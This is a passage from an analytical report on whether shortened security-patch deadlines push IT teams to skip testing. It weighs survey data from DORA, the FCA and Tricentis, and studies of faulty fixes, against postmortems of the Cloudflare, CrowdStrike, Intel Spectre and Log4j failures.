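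Both accounts are plausible, but they can explain almost anything after the fact. Hollnagel's principle fits a team that skips its tests to meet the deadline, trading thoroughness for efficiency, but it also fits a team that makes the opposite trade by running the tests and missing the deadline. To be useful here, the theories have to predict which of these a team will do. Since managers see late patches and seldom see skipped tests, the natural prediction is that teams will skip tests before they miss deadlines.

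Records of patches and tests would count against Rasmussen's account if they showed that teams skipped tests only in declared emergencies and returned to full testing afterward, even after several emergencies had passed without trouble. If Rasmussen is right, the normal level of testing should drift lower each time. The records would count against Hollnagel's principle if a team with the same staff and tools handled many more patches, met shorter deadlines and still tested each patch as thoroughly. A team that did this by buying more automation would not be a counterexample, because it would have paid for the extra thoroughness with money instead of time.

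Teams may also miss a short deadline rather than skip tests, especially where the deadline is only advice. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a cloud security company, said in comments published by Security Magazine that patching every flaw within 24 hours "ignores the reality of modern cloud environments". If many teams run late, short deadlines will cause fewer skipped tests than the two theories suggest.

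### What practitioners said in November 2026

Several people in the industry have said publicly that teams are skipping tests. In the Reuters story that The Straits Times carried, Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Itzchakov added that these patches often change components that everything else depends on, such as the core of an operating system. If so, teams are skipping tests on the components where a fault would spread furthest.

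Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes online safety, told Fortune, "We don't always have time to fully test every update" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Steinhauer blamed the number of updates and the speed at which attackers exploit known flaws, which supports the queue explanation as much as the deadline one. Steinhauer also thinks the disruption is worth accepting for now, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

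Most of the others Forlini quotes have something to sell:

| Speaker | Position | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Collins | Chief executive of WanAware, an IT platform company | AI finds flaws at machine speed, while testing still happens at human speed |
| Amit Shah | Founder of InstaLILY AI, an AI company | The person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects |
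| Nikesh Arora | Chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a security company | A "deluge of patches" is overwhelming IT teams |

Itzchakov's company also sells security services. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but companies selling faster or more automated security work benefit if customers believe that manual work can't keep up. Arora's remark is about the number of patches and doesn't mention testing. Shah describes a subtler problem than a skipped test, which is that an approval can be given on time and still be worthless if the approver doesn't know what the patch could break.

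None of them said how many patches were installed untested, or named a patch and the test it missed. They also spoke during a run of outages, when reporters wanted explanations and hurried patching was an obvious one. Their statements are good evidence that teams sometimes skip tests, but can't show that teams skip them more often than in 2025.

Bank of America has given a clearer idea of the workload. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that the bank brought in 1,000 outside contractors to help 3,000 existing staff with patches and other fixes for flaws that AI had found. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous quarter, but that figure also includes work on anti-money-laundering rules.

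The hiring shows that a large bank can add staff instead of dropping checks. But a third more people is a modest increase if the number of patches has grown several times over, and new contractors don't know the bank's systems. At the payment company, for example, a newcomer wouldn't know that one shop puts slashes in its invoice numbers, so they might not think to test them. Smaller organizations can't hire on this scale.

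### Has anyone counted the skipped tests?

No survey or set of logs from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure directly how often teams skip tests on security patches. The closest is a survey of 2,501 executives, investors, developers and testers, described in *60% of Global Organizations are Shipping Untested Code* (2026) by Tricentis, which sells testing software. The survey found that 60% of organizations deploy untested code. The main reasons included pressure from leaders to put speed first (32%) and more AI-generated code than teams could fully test (30%).

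The 2026 survey supports the idea that time pressure leads people to skip tests knowingly. IT Pro's *Poor software testing risks software outages* reports that in the 2025 edition, organizations mostly blamed accidents for releasing untested code, and nearly half of the respondents felt pressure to shorten release cycles. But the share deploying untested code was already 63% in 2025, so it did not rise as AI sped up development. That share includes organizations that leave one minor feature untested as well as those that test nothing. The question also covers only companies' releases of their own code, which is just part of what they install. Tricentis ran the 2026 survey in April, two months before CISA issued its new deadlines.

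The best numbers on patch testing predate the shorter deadlines. *Not as easy as just update* surveyed administrators in August and September 2021. Only 12% said they did no testing, but just 36% had a dedicated test environment, and about half used staged rollouts. Staged rollouts were more common at organizations with at least 250 employees (57%) than at smaller ones (34%). After installation, 80% relied on user reports to check that a patch was working.

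So some teams did little testing even before deadlines got shorter. If a company installed a patch untested in November 2026, an investigator can't conclude that a short deadline was the reason, because the company may have worked that way for years. The 2021 figures may also make testing habits look better than they were, since administrators were describing their own habits and may not have wanted to admit to bad ones.

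Newer surveys measure how quickly organizations patch. Adaptiva's *State of Patch Management Report 2026* (2026), which surveyed more than 200 IT and security professionals, found that most organizations now deploy patches within six days. This is hard to reconcile with Verizon's median of 43 days, though the two may cover different patches and measure from different starting points. Even if patching has become that much faster, the gain could have come from automation, quicker approvals or less testing, and the average time alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

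Many companies could answer this question with records they already keep. Change-management systems log when each patch was installed, and automated test systems log which tests ran and when. By matching these logs for the months before and after June 2026, companies could see what share of patches had completed a test before installation, and whether that share fell most for patches with a three-day deadline. If it fell just as much for patches with no new deadline, the growing number of patches would be the more likely cause.

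## Do faster changes fail more often?

Skipping a test does harm only if the change then fails, and the largest body of research on software releases suggests that fast teams need not fail more often than slow ones. It comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a group that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA surveys technology workers about how often they release software and how often a release goes wrong. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. If that also holds for patches, the payment company could install them in three days instead of 30 without having more outages.

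### Teams that are both fast and stable

Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's survey in June and July 2025. They estimated how often their organization releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and the change failure rate, or share of changes that go wrong. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups by their answers to these and other questions, including some about burnout. Two groups, together 40% of respondents, released quickly and had few failures. Another group, with 10% of respondents, did badly on both.

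A team can therefore be fast without being unstable. But 15% of respondents belonged to a group that was slow and stable, so slowness doesn't seem to cause failures either. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether a slow team would stay stable if it sped up. DORA's example of speed without stability is confusing, because the same report describes that group as slow to release.

The answers are also respondents' own estimates. Someone proud of their team may overrate both its speed and its stability, which would make the two appear related. Respondents chose from broad bands, and about 38% put their change failure rate above 16%, while fewer than 9% put it at 2% or less. DORA advises teams to compare an application with its own past rather than with other people's applications.

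### Do approval boards prevent failures?

Many organizations have a change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the team, approve or refuse risky changes. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA reports that its 2019 research found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with lower change failure rates. It also found that heavy approval processes lead teams to release larger batches less often, which is associated with more failures.

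The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, drew on earlier DORA surveys and was harsher about outside approval. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, it reports that such approval slowed teams down, had no correlation with change failure rate and was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Separate research in Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and the change failure rate. But it found that effective change management was generally associated with much better availability, so its results don't support dropping the rest of the process.

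The lack of a correlation doesn't prove that approval boards are useless. DORA notes that organizations often respond to outages by adding more approvals. If it is mainly the least stable companies that set up boards, those boards could prevent some failures and the companies could still be no more stable than average.

Boards also reject very few changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, reports in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) that boards approved over 90% of major changes, meaning those that a firm considers high-risk or high-impact. Some boards did not reject a single change in 2019. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK’s financial firms still rely on legacy tech* gives the exact approval figure as 93%. The FCA suggests that many boards do more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to inspect them. Staff may prepare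 a change more carefully when they know that a board will look at it, but approval rates wouldn't reveal that effect.

It makes sense for the payment company to replace the meeting but keep the review by a second person. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests do most of the checking. When the patch comes from outside the company, the colleague usually can't judge the code, but can confirm that the tests ran, that they included the shop with slashes in its invoice numbers, and that a rollback is ready.

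### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA's review has better data than DORA's surveys in one respect, because it uses firms' own records of changes and incidents. It covered more than a million changes made in 2019 by 23 firms (eight in wholesale finance, eight in retail and seven in insurance). Of these changes, 1.6% caused an incident. For major changes the rate was 3.8%, or 2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes. Firms blamed the higher rate on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up.

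Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases got better scores from the FCA. However, the score combined how many incidents a firm's changes caused, how severe they were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed. A firm that releases often could score well by fixing its failures quickly, even if it has as many as other firms. Firms that deployed at least weekly also had other advantages. They tended to have less outdated technology, and 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment.

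However, firms that did more of their work using DevOps methods, in which the same people build and run the software and release it often, had a slightly higher change failure rate. The FCA considered the sample of 23 firms too small to draw a conclusion from this. The same caution should apply to its more welcome findings, which come from the same firms.

The figures on emergency changes are the most relevant to patch deadlines, because the FCA defines an emergency change as one that follows an expedited process and gives installing a security patch as an example. Of more than 33,000 emergency changes, 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly below the overall rate. If hurry causes failures, the rate for emergency changes should have been higher.

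This is the best evidence against the claim that hurried changes are more dangerous, but it is weaker than it looks. The overall failure rate includes major changes, which raise it. If each change belongs to only one category, the rate without major changes is roughly 1.4%, so emergency changes did about as well as other changes of ordinary size. The FCA also suggests that some failures went uncounted because staff had already opened an incident for the problem they were trying to fix. Security patches often aren't responses to outages, so fewer of their failures would go uncounted for this reason. Many emergency changes may also be very simple, such as restarting a server or undoing a recent mistake. The review gives no separate rate for security patches.

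"Expedited" changes may still have been tested. Some firms labeled almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% across the whole sample, and firms that use the label that often may well still run most of their normal tests. The figures show that firms could speed up approval and testing in 2019 without an obvious rise in failures, but not what happens when a team skips the tests.

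### What a change failure rate leaves out

The payment company could lower its change failure rate by installing patches one at a time, without making any patch safer. Suppose it has ten patches, each with a 2% chance of breaking something. If it installs them separately, it should expect 2% of its changes to fail. If it installs all ten together, the combined change has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of failing. This effect alone would make teams with frequent, small releases look more stable in a survey.

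Small changes make it easier to find and remove a faulty patch, but the company installing them often can't choose their size. An administrator who installs Microsoft's cumulative Windows update in three days instead of 30 gets the same large bundle sooner. Firefox's move to roughly weekly updates is closer to what DORA recommends, because Mozilla made the changes smaller.

A lower failure rate can also come with more outages. If the company used to install 10 patches a month and 3% failed, it had a failure about every three months. If it now installs 60 and only 1% fail, it has one about every seven weeks. When Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled, it revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). With twice as many changes, Spotify's failure rate would have to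 fall by half to keep the number of failures constant.

The rate also counts a brief slowdown and a day-long outage as one failure each. In the FCA's data, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. Failed changes tend to cause severe incidents, perhaps because the same change goes to many machines at once. A staged rollout can limit that damage even if it doesn't lower the failure rate.

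### What happened when Firefox sped up

A better test is to follow one product through a change of pace. In 2011 Mozilla moved Firefox from major releases that could be a year or more apart to one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared the versions before and after the change. With the faster schedule, users did not run into significantly more bugs after a release and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it.

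Mozilla changed what it tested when it switched Firefox to faster releases. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual system tests between 2006 and 2012. Before the switch, testers ran the whole suite for each release. Afterward they ran a narrower set and focused more on the riskiest features and regressions. Mozilla also had to hire more contractors, because the faster schedule made it hard to keep a large community of volunteer testers.

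Mozilla left some tests out, and quality mostly held up. But it chose which tests to leave out according to risk and paid for extra people to run the others, which is very different from dropping whichever test comes last on the third day. It also had six weeks per release and was testing its own code, whereas a company that gets somebody else's patch has less time and knows less about where the risk is.

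### Does AI make releases less stable?

DORA's findings on AI fit badly with its claim that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. In 2024, it estimated that for every 25% increase in AI adoption, delivery speed fell by 1.5% and instability rose by 7.2%. Instability here combines the change failure rate with the share of releases that teams make only to repair an earlier problem. In 2025, people who used AI more reported both faster delivery and more instability.

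DORA's explanation is that AI produces more changes than the surrounding tests and procedures can safely handle. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". One developer DORA interviewed also had shorter deadlines because managers expected AI to speed up the work.

DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA checked this because teams that release faster might also repair their failures faster, so that users barely notice them.

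The 2025 analysis compares people in similar circumstances who differ in AI adoption, and DORA acknowledges that such data can't establish causation. Its measure of adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People who trust the output more may check it less, so part of the effect may come from missing checks rather than from AI itself. DORA designed this measure for the 2025 survey, so the size of the effect isn't comparable with the 2024 figures.

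The survey is also old by the standards of AI. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode where it makes changes on its own, so the results are limited evidence about patching agents. DORA published another report in May 2026, but it covered the financial return on AI. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, sums up that report's message as AI scaling up whatever problems an organization already has.

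### How often is the fix itself faulty?

None of this research separates security patches from other changes. The best source on security patches alone is *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. It found that about 7% of the fixes were incomplete and nearly 5% damaged the software in some way. Regression tests can catch the damage, but a company that installs an incomplete fix is still open to attack even though it has met its deadline.

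*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) found higher rates than Li and Paxson did. It covered fixes of all kinds, not just security fixes, in four large operating systems. Depending on the system, between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes affected users and were incorrect, meaning that they failed to solve the original problem or created a new one. Fixes for concurrency bugs, where parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were wrong 39% of the time. Operating systems are unusually complicated, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies.

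| Source | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, all changes | The change caused an incident | 1.6% |
| FCA, major changes | Same | 3.8% |
| FCA, emergency changes | The change caused a new incident | 1.5% |
| DORA 2025, middle respondent | The change degraded service and needed a repair (own estimate) | 8–16% |
| Li and Paxson | The security fix damaged the software | Nearly 5% |
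| Li and Paxson | The security fix left part of the hole open | 7% |
| Yin and colleagues | The fix was incorrect and affected users | 14.8–24.4% |

These rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The FCA's million changes include many small, routine ones, while Li and Paxson counted individual fixes in source code. A faulty fix won't cause an incident at the payment company if the fault is in a feature the company doesn't use. But the new version of the web library that rejects `INV%2F2231` would probably not count as faulty in either study of fixes, since it does what its maintainer intended. So the company's risk from a patch could be lower or higher than 5%.

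Bundling fixes makes an update more likely to do damage. If 5% of fixes do some damage and faults are independent, an update containing 20 fixes has about a 64% chance of including at least one that does. Most companies would never notice the damage, but Microsoft now fixes so many flaws in a month that at least one fix probably harms someone.

Both studies predate AI-written patches, and neither shows whether rushed fixes are worse. But Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code matters, and a short deadline could mean that more fixes are written by developers who don't know the code, if the work goes to whoever is free.

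### Saving time by waiting less or by checking less

The research is mostly consistent once you account for how the time was saved. The fast, stable teams that DORA describes save time by automating tests, making changes smaller and not waiting for meetings. Waiting a month for a maintenance window makes a patch safer only if somebody tests it during that month or other users find its faults first. By cutting idle waiting, a company can install patches much sooner without skipping any checks.

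Leaving out a check saves time too, but DORA's surveys don't support doing so. If the partner-bank trial is the only test that includes a payment with a slash in the invoice number, dropping it lets the regression reach customers, however good the company's automation is. If the automated suite already includes such a payment, dropping the trial may do no harm. The experiments on time pressure described earlier also suggest that hurried people find fewer defects in total. The effect of a short deadline on the failure rate therefore depends on how a team meets it, and teams without automation have fewer safe ways to do so.

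Surveys can show that faster companies have fewer failures even if hurrying does harm, because skill makes a company both faster and more reliable, which confounds the comparison. Suppose company A has good automated tests, installs patches in two days and sees 2% of them fail, while company B tests by hand, takes 30 days and sees 8% fail. A new rule then makes both halve their time, and each drops a check. The failure rate rises to 3% at A and 16% at B. A survey taken before or after the rule would show that the faster company is more stable, although speeding up made both companies less stable.

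To isolate the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to compare similar patches at the same organization with different deadlines. CISA's new deadlines allow such a comparison. For known exploited flaws that give total control of an internal machine, the deadline fell from about two weeks to three days if an attacker can automate the attack, but stayed at 14 days if not. If short deadlines cause failures, the failure rate should rise for the automatable flaws and stay about the same for the others. To show whether skipped tests caused the additional failures, agencies would also need to record which tests they ran.

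The comparison would be imperfect because automatable flaws may occur in different kinds of software from other flaws, and an agency may take testers off the 14-day patches to finish the three-day ones. Patches in both groups would then fail more often, which would hide part of the effect of the shorter deadline. A company could avoid the difference in software by randomly assigning its low-risk patches three-day or 14-day deadlines, though staff may not feel much pressure over patches they know aren't urgent.

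To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% with reasonable confidence, either study would need about 3,800 changes in each group. Installing one bad patch on 1,000 identical servers doesn't count as 1,000 changes, because the servers would all fail for the same reason. No single agency is likely to install enough different patches in a year, so CISA would have to pool the records of many agencies.

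## What do postmortems of security-driven outages show?

Failure rates can show whether hurried changes go wrong more often, but not how they go wrong. The best sources for that are postmortems, which some operators publish after an outage to describe the timeline, the faulty code and the checks that missed it. Operators have reasons to play down their own mistakes, but usually nobody else has the logs.

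### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall (WAF) reads incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. In early December 2025, a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of the popular web framework React, became public. It let attackers run code on other people's servers. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), a changelog entry, shows that the company had deployed a firewall rule against the attack by December 2. The rule only mitigated the flaw, so customers still had to patch their own servers.

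A firewall can only judge the part of a request that it reads. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 KB of each request's content in memory for inspection, while Next.js, a framework built on React, accepts up to 1 MB by default. An attacker could presumably have put the harmful part of a request beyond the first 128 KB. Engineers therefore decided to enlarge this buffer to 1 MB. In a postmortem published on the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) describes what happened next:

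1. Engineers began installing the larger buffer through the company's gradual rollout system.
2. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the new size. They didn't need the tool just then and customer traffic didn't depend on it, so they decided to switch it off.
3. They used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. It works through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which has no staged rollout and reaches every server within seconds.
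4. At 08:47 UTC the change went out, and by 08:48 it had reached the whole network. Nearly every request to the affected websites now returned an error.
5. At 08:50 automated alerts fired and Cloudflare declared an incident.
6. At 09:11 engineers reversed the change, and a minute later all traffic was back to normal.

The 25-minute outage hit customers who were still on the older of Cloudflare's two proxies (the programs that pass requests along) and used the company's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic.

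The bug that caused the outage was years old. Cloudflare kept its test rules in a separate list, and a rule in the main list, marked "execute", made the proxy run them. The kill switch correctly made the proxy skip that rule. A later line of code then tried to read the results that every "execute" rule was supposed to have produced, and crashed because there were none. Nobody had triggered the bug before because nobody had used the kill switch on an "execute" rule.

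The larger buffer did not break anything, and its staged rollout revealed the problem with the testing tool early. The side change caused the outage. It probably got less attention because turning off an internal tool sounds much safer than changing how a firewall reads requests.

Cloudflare's engineers followed a written procedure for the kill switch and broke no rules to meet a deadline. In a later post, the company attributed the change to urgency, writing that "we needed to get ahead of the attackers". Urgency was a good reason to enlarge the buffer quickly, but a weaker one for switching off a testing tool everywhere at once. Taking an extra hour to switch it off in stages would have added little risk, because the earlier firewall rule was already blocking attacks that fit within the old buffer.

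Engineers could have found the bug by flipping the switch on one test server with the old proxy and the standard rules, then sending it a single ordinary request, because almost every request to an affected site failed. A canary release to 1% of servers would also have caught it, and only about 0.28% of requests would have failed if those servers carried a typical mix of traffic.

### What had Cloudflare promised after November?

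Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage less than three weeks earlier, on November 18, 2025. It involved a file that the company's software uses to tell bots from people. The software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every server, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. In its postmortem, Cloudflare traces the outage to a change in database permissions. One query listed columns without specifying a database. The new permissions gave it access to a second database, so it returned duplicates, and the file more than doubled in size. Each server had set aside memory for 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer proxy crashed. Most traffic was down or disrupted for about three hours.

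Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, but the damage still spread because the file the database produced went everywhere at once. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. The file was wrong only when the query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack.

Routine database maintenance, not a failed patch, caused Cloudflare's November outage. Cloudflare's December postmortem says that outage and the December one both followed "a deployment to help mitigate a security issue", but that description fits only the bot file, not the database change that caused the fault.

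In its November postmortem, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as customer input, add more global kill switches, keep error reports from overloading its systems, and review how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. The review might have uncovered the old bug in time. The plan to add kill switches looks unfortunate in hindsight, since a kill switch sent to the whole network caused the next outage 17 days later.

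Cloudflare had also told hundreds of customers that it would stop single updates from causing widespread failures. On December 5 it admitted that it hadn't finished this work, which it said would probably have helped. It then froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a fuller plan two weeks later. New software at Cloudflare goes first to employees' traffic, then to non-paying customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and the system reverses it automatically if errors rise. Configuration changes skipped all of this and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and it gave itself until the end of March 2026 to put configuration changes through the same process as software. The plan also covered emergency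 access, because in both outages the company's own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs.

### An outage caused by the reform

One of the changes made under this plan itself caused an outage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and staff used to remove these blocks by hand when customers asked. To make removal safer, engineers wrote a task that regularly deleted blocks awaiting removal. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task's request for these blocks included the `pending_delete` setting but gave it no value. The server ignored the empty setting and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

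An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, and the services that used them were unreachable. The damage was limited to those blocks because the task worked through them gradually.

This case is a useful comparison because nobody was in a hurry. The faulty code was in the code base for 15 days before its release, and the bug went unnoticed. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what the task would do when it ran by itself, and the test environment's sample data was not realistic enough to expose the problem.

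It also shows the limits of rollback. Stopping the task took a moment, but restoring the last addresses took more than four hours because, for some customers, the task had also deleted the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's services. Some patches also alter stored data, for example by converting a database to a new format, and reinstalling the old program does not convert it back.

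### What has Cloudflare changed since?

On May 1, 2026, a month after its target, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them in stages and automatically reverses them if it detects errors. It covers the kind of file that failed in November and the kind of switch that failed in December. If a server receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good one, it usually lets traffic through without the feature that the file configures instead of returning errors.

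Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering rules and made them mandatory. AI systems check code against the rules and send suspected violations to a person. Cloudflare claims that reviewers would have rejected the code behind both 2025 outages if it had enforced these rules earlier. That may be true, but it is easy to write a rule against a known mistake. The December bug was also many years old, so reviewing only new code would not have caught it in time.

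The changes do not seem to have made Cloudflare slow to release updates. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, went through more than 50 staged deployments in one week that spring, with updates reaching free customers first and the most critical groups last. It is harder to judge whether the network is now more reliable. Cloudflare's dashboard and API failed for over two hours on November 26, 2026, but APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026) records that the delivery of cached files was unaffected. It gives no cause for the outage.

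### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's outage was far more damaging. The company's security program, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike sends Falcon two kinds of updates. New versions of the program go through extensive tests, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe new attack techniques to look for, so that it can respond quickly to attackers. It classes these files as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification tests use the files current at the time, so files released later do not go through them.

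CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to communicate with each other. Each rule of this type could set conditions on 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20.

The mismatch got past a whole series of checks:

- Nothing compared the two numbers when CrowdStrike built the program.
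- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st piece of information. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to look for the missing one.
- A stress test in March also passed.
- CrowdStrike released several rules of this type that spring, and they all worked, because they used the wildcard too.
- A validator examined each new file before release, but it assumed that the program would supply all 21 pieces.

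On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required its Falcon software to check the 21st value in a list. The list had no 21st value, so the next time Windows reported the type of activity the rules covered, Falcon read past the end of the list into other memory and the computer crashed. Because Falcon loads early when Windows starts, a machine could crash again before it received a corrected file.

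The CrowdStrike update disabled millions of Windows computers worldwide, The Hacker News (2024) reported. Airlines, banks and healthcare services were among those affected, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. About 99% of Falcon Sensor installations were not back online until July 29, ten days later.

CrowdStrike's update was routine, not a response to an emergency. *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), published by the company, describes it as "part of regular operations". CrowdStrike had built a fast channel for urgent threats but also used it for routine updates, which it checked less than the program itself. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike wrote that it released the July rules because it trusted the March tests, the validator and the earlier successes. Hollnagel wrote about this kind of assumption.

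None of the earlier checks loaded the new file into Falcon on a real Windows machine. Loading it would very likely have crashed the machine within minutes. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule this way. It also releases rules in stages, starting with a canary group, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Some of the missing checks took little work to add. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote the check that compares the two numbers, and it was in use eight days later.

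### Intel's withdrawn fix for Spectre

Cloudflare's kill switch and CrowdStrike's file caused immediately obvious faults. Intel released a security fix with a less obvious fault in January 2018, after researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. To block one variant, Intel changed its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and computer makers distributed the change in firmware updates.

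- January 11: Intel acknowledged that computers with two older generations of its processors were restarting more often after the update.
- January 17: Intel added four more generations, including the previous year's, as TechCentral.ie's *Spectre CPU patches can cause unwanted reboots, Intel warns* (2018) reports. By then it had issued updates for 90% of the processors it had launched in the past five years, according to an Intel post quoted in HUP's *Firmware Updates and Initial Performance Data for Data Center Systems*. It still advised its partners to keep releasing them, because they protected against the attack, PC Perspective's *Intel Responds to Reboot Issues with Meltdown and Spectre Updates* (2018) noted.
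- January 22: Intel reversed itself and told everyone to stop installing the update, in a statement that DVHardware reproduced. It asked partners to test an early version of the replacement instead, according to Redmond Magazine's *Intel Meltdown Patch Reboot Problems* (2018).

Microsoft then released an emergency Windows update solely to turn off this protection. Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* warns that the instability could cause lost or corrupted data, and says that as of January 25 there were no known reports of anyone using this variant of Spectre to attack customers. For those two weeks, the fix had done more visible harm than the flaw. The update left Microsoft's other Spectre protections in place, so the rollback sacrificed less security than removing all of them would have.

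A short test on one machine would probably miss a fault like this. Suppose the new microcode causes one extra restart per machine every 30 days. A team watching one machine for a day has about a 3% chance of seeing it. With 1,000 machines, the team should see about 33 extra restarts that day, which would stand out if the whole group normally has only a few. For intermittent faults, the number of machines in the canary matters as much as how long it runs. The canary also has to include affected processors, since not every generation had the problem.

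By March 2018, Intel's *Microcode Revision Guidance* (2018) listed each update as planned, pre-beta, beta or ready for production. In the beta stage, customers could test the microcode themselves under a confidentiality agreement. This suggests that such a stage had been missing in January, when much of the testing in effect took place on computers already in use.

### Log4j and the incomplete fix

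A hurried fix can also fail without causing an outage, by fixing only part of the flaw. This happened in December 2021 with Log4j, a free library that thousands of Java programs use to record their activity. If an attacker got certain text into those records, for example by typing it into a search box, Log4j could download and run the attacker's code.

An engineer at Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on November 24. According to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), somebody else made the flaw public before a fixed version was available. Attackers therefore already knew about it while the maintainers were working on the fix.

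The Log4j maintainers released version 2.15.0, which turned the dangerous feature off by default and restricted what it could connect to. Within days, researchers found that attackers could get around this in some less common configurations. Version 2.16.0, released on December 13, removed the feature from log messages altogether. The maintainers first rated the remaining hole 3.7 out of 10 because they thought it only let attackers crash a program. They raised the score to 9.0 after researchers showed that attackers could also use it to run code (Apache Software Foundation, *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*). A company that postponed the second update because of the low score would have badly underestimated its risk.

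Versions 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 fixed two more flaws, which became public on December 18 and 28, according to Vumetric's database. Only 2.16.0 corrected the original fix, though people often describe all three releases that way. The two later flaws had been in Log4j since its early versions and were discovered because so many people were now examining the code.

Some of the advice for people who could not update right away was also wrong. The maintainers had suggested changing a setting to disable the feature, but later listed this among their "discredited" measures because it left some attack routes open. Teams that relied on the setting could have wrongly believed they were safe.

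Log4j 2.15.0 was a plausible but incorrect patch. Ordinary regression tests would not have exposed the flaw, because the library still did its normal work. A canary deployment would not have exposed it either, because a server with an incomplete fix behaves normally until someone attacks it. Running variations of the attack against Log4j in several different configurations could have exposed it.

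The repeated updates also took time, and the Review Board found that they contributed to "patching fatigue". One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaws. Each update also risked breaking programs that depended on the features it removed or renamed.

### Which checks were missing?

The table includes all three Cloudflare outages because the two without an urgent threat help show how much urgency mattered.

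| Case | Was the change made under threat? | Which check was missing? | Would a regression test have caught the fault? | Would a staged rollout have limited it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No | A size check on the new file, and staged release of the file | Yes, if it built the file with the new permissions | Yes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | A trial of the kill switch on the old proxy, and staged release | Yes, with a single ordinary request | Yes |
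| Cloudflare, February 2026 | No | A test of the cleanup task running by itself | Yes, with realistic data | It did, to 25% of the address blocks |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No specific threat | Loading the file on a real machine, and staged release | Yes, almost at once | Yes |
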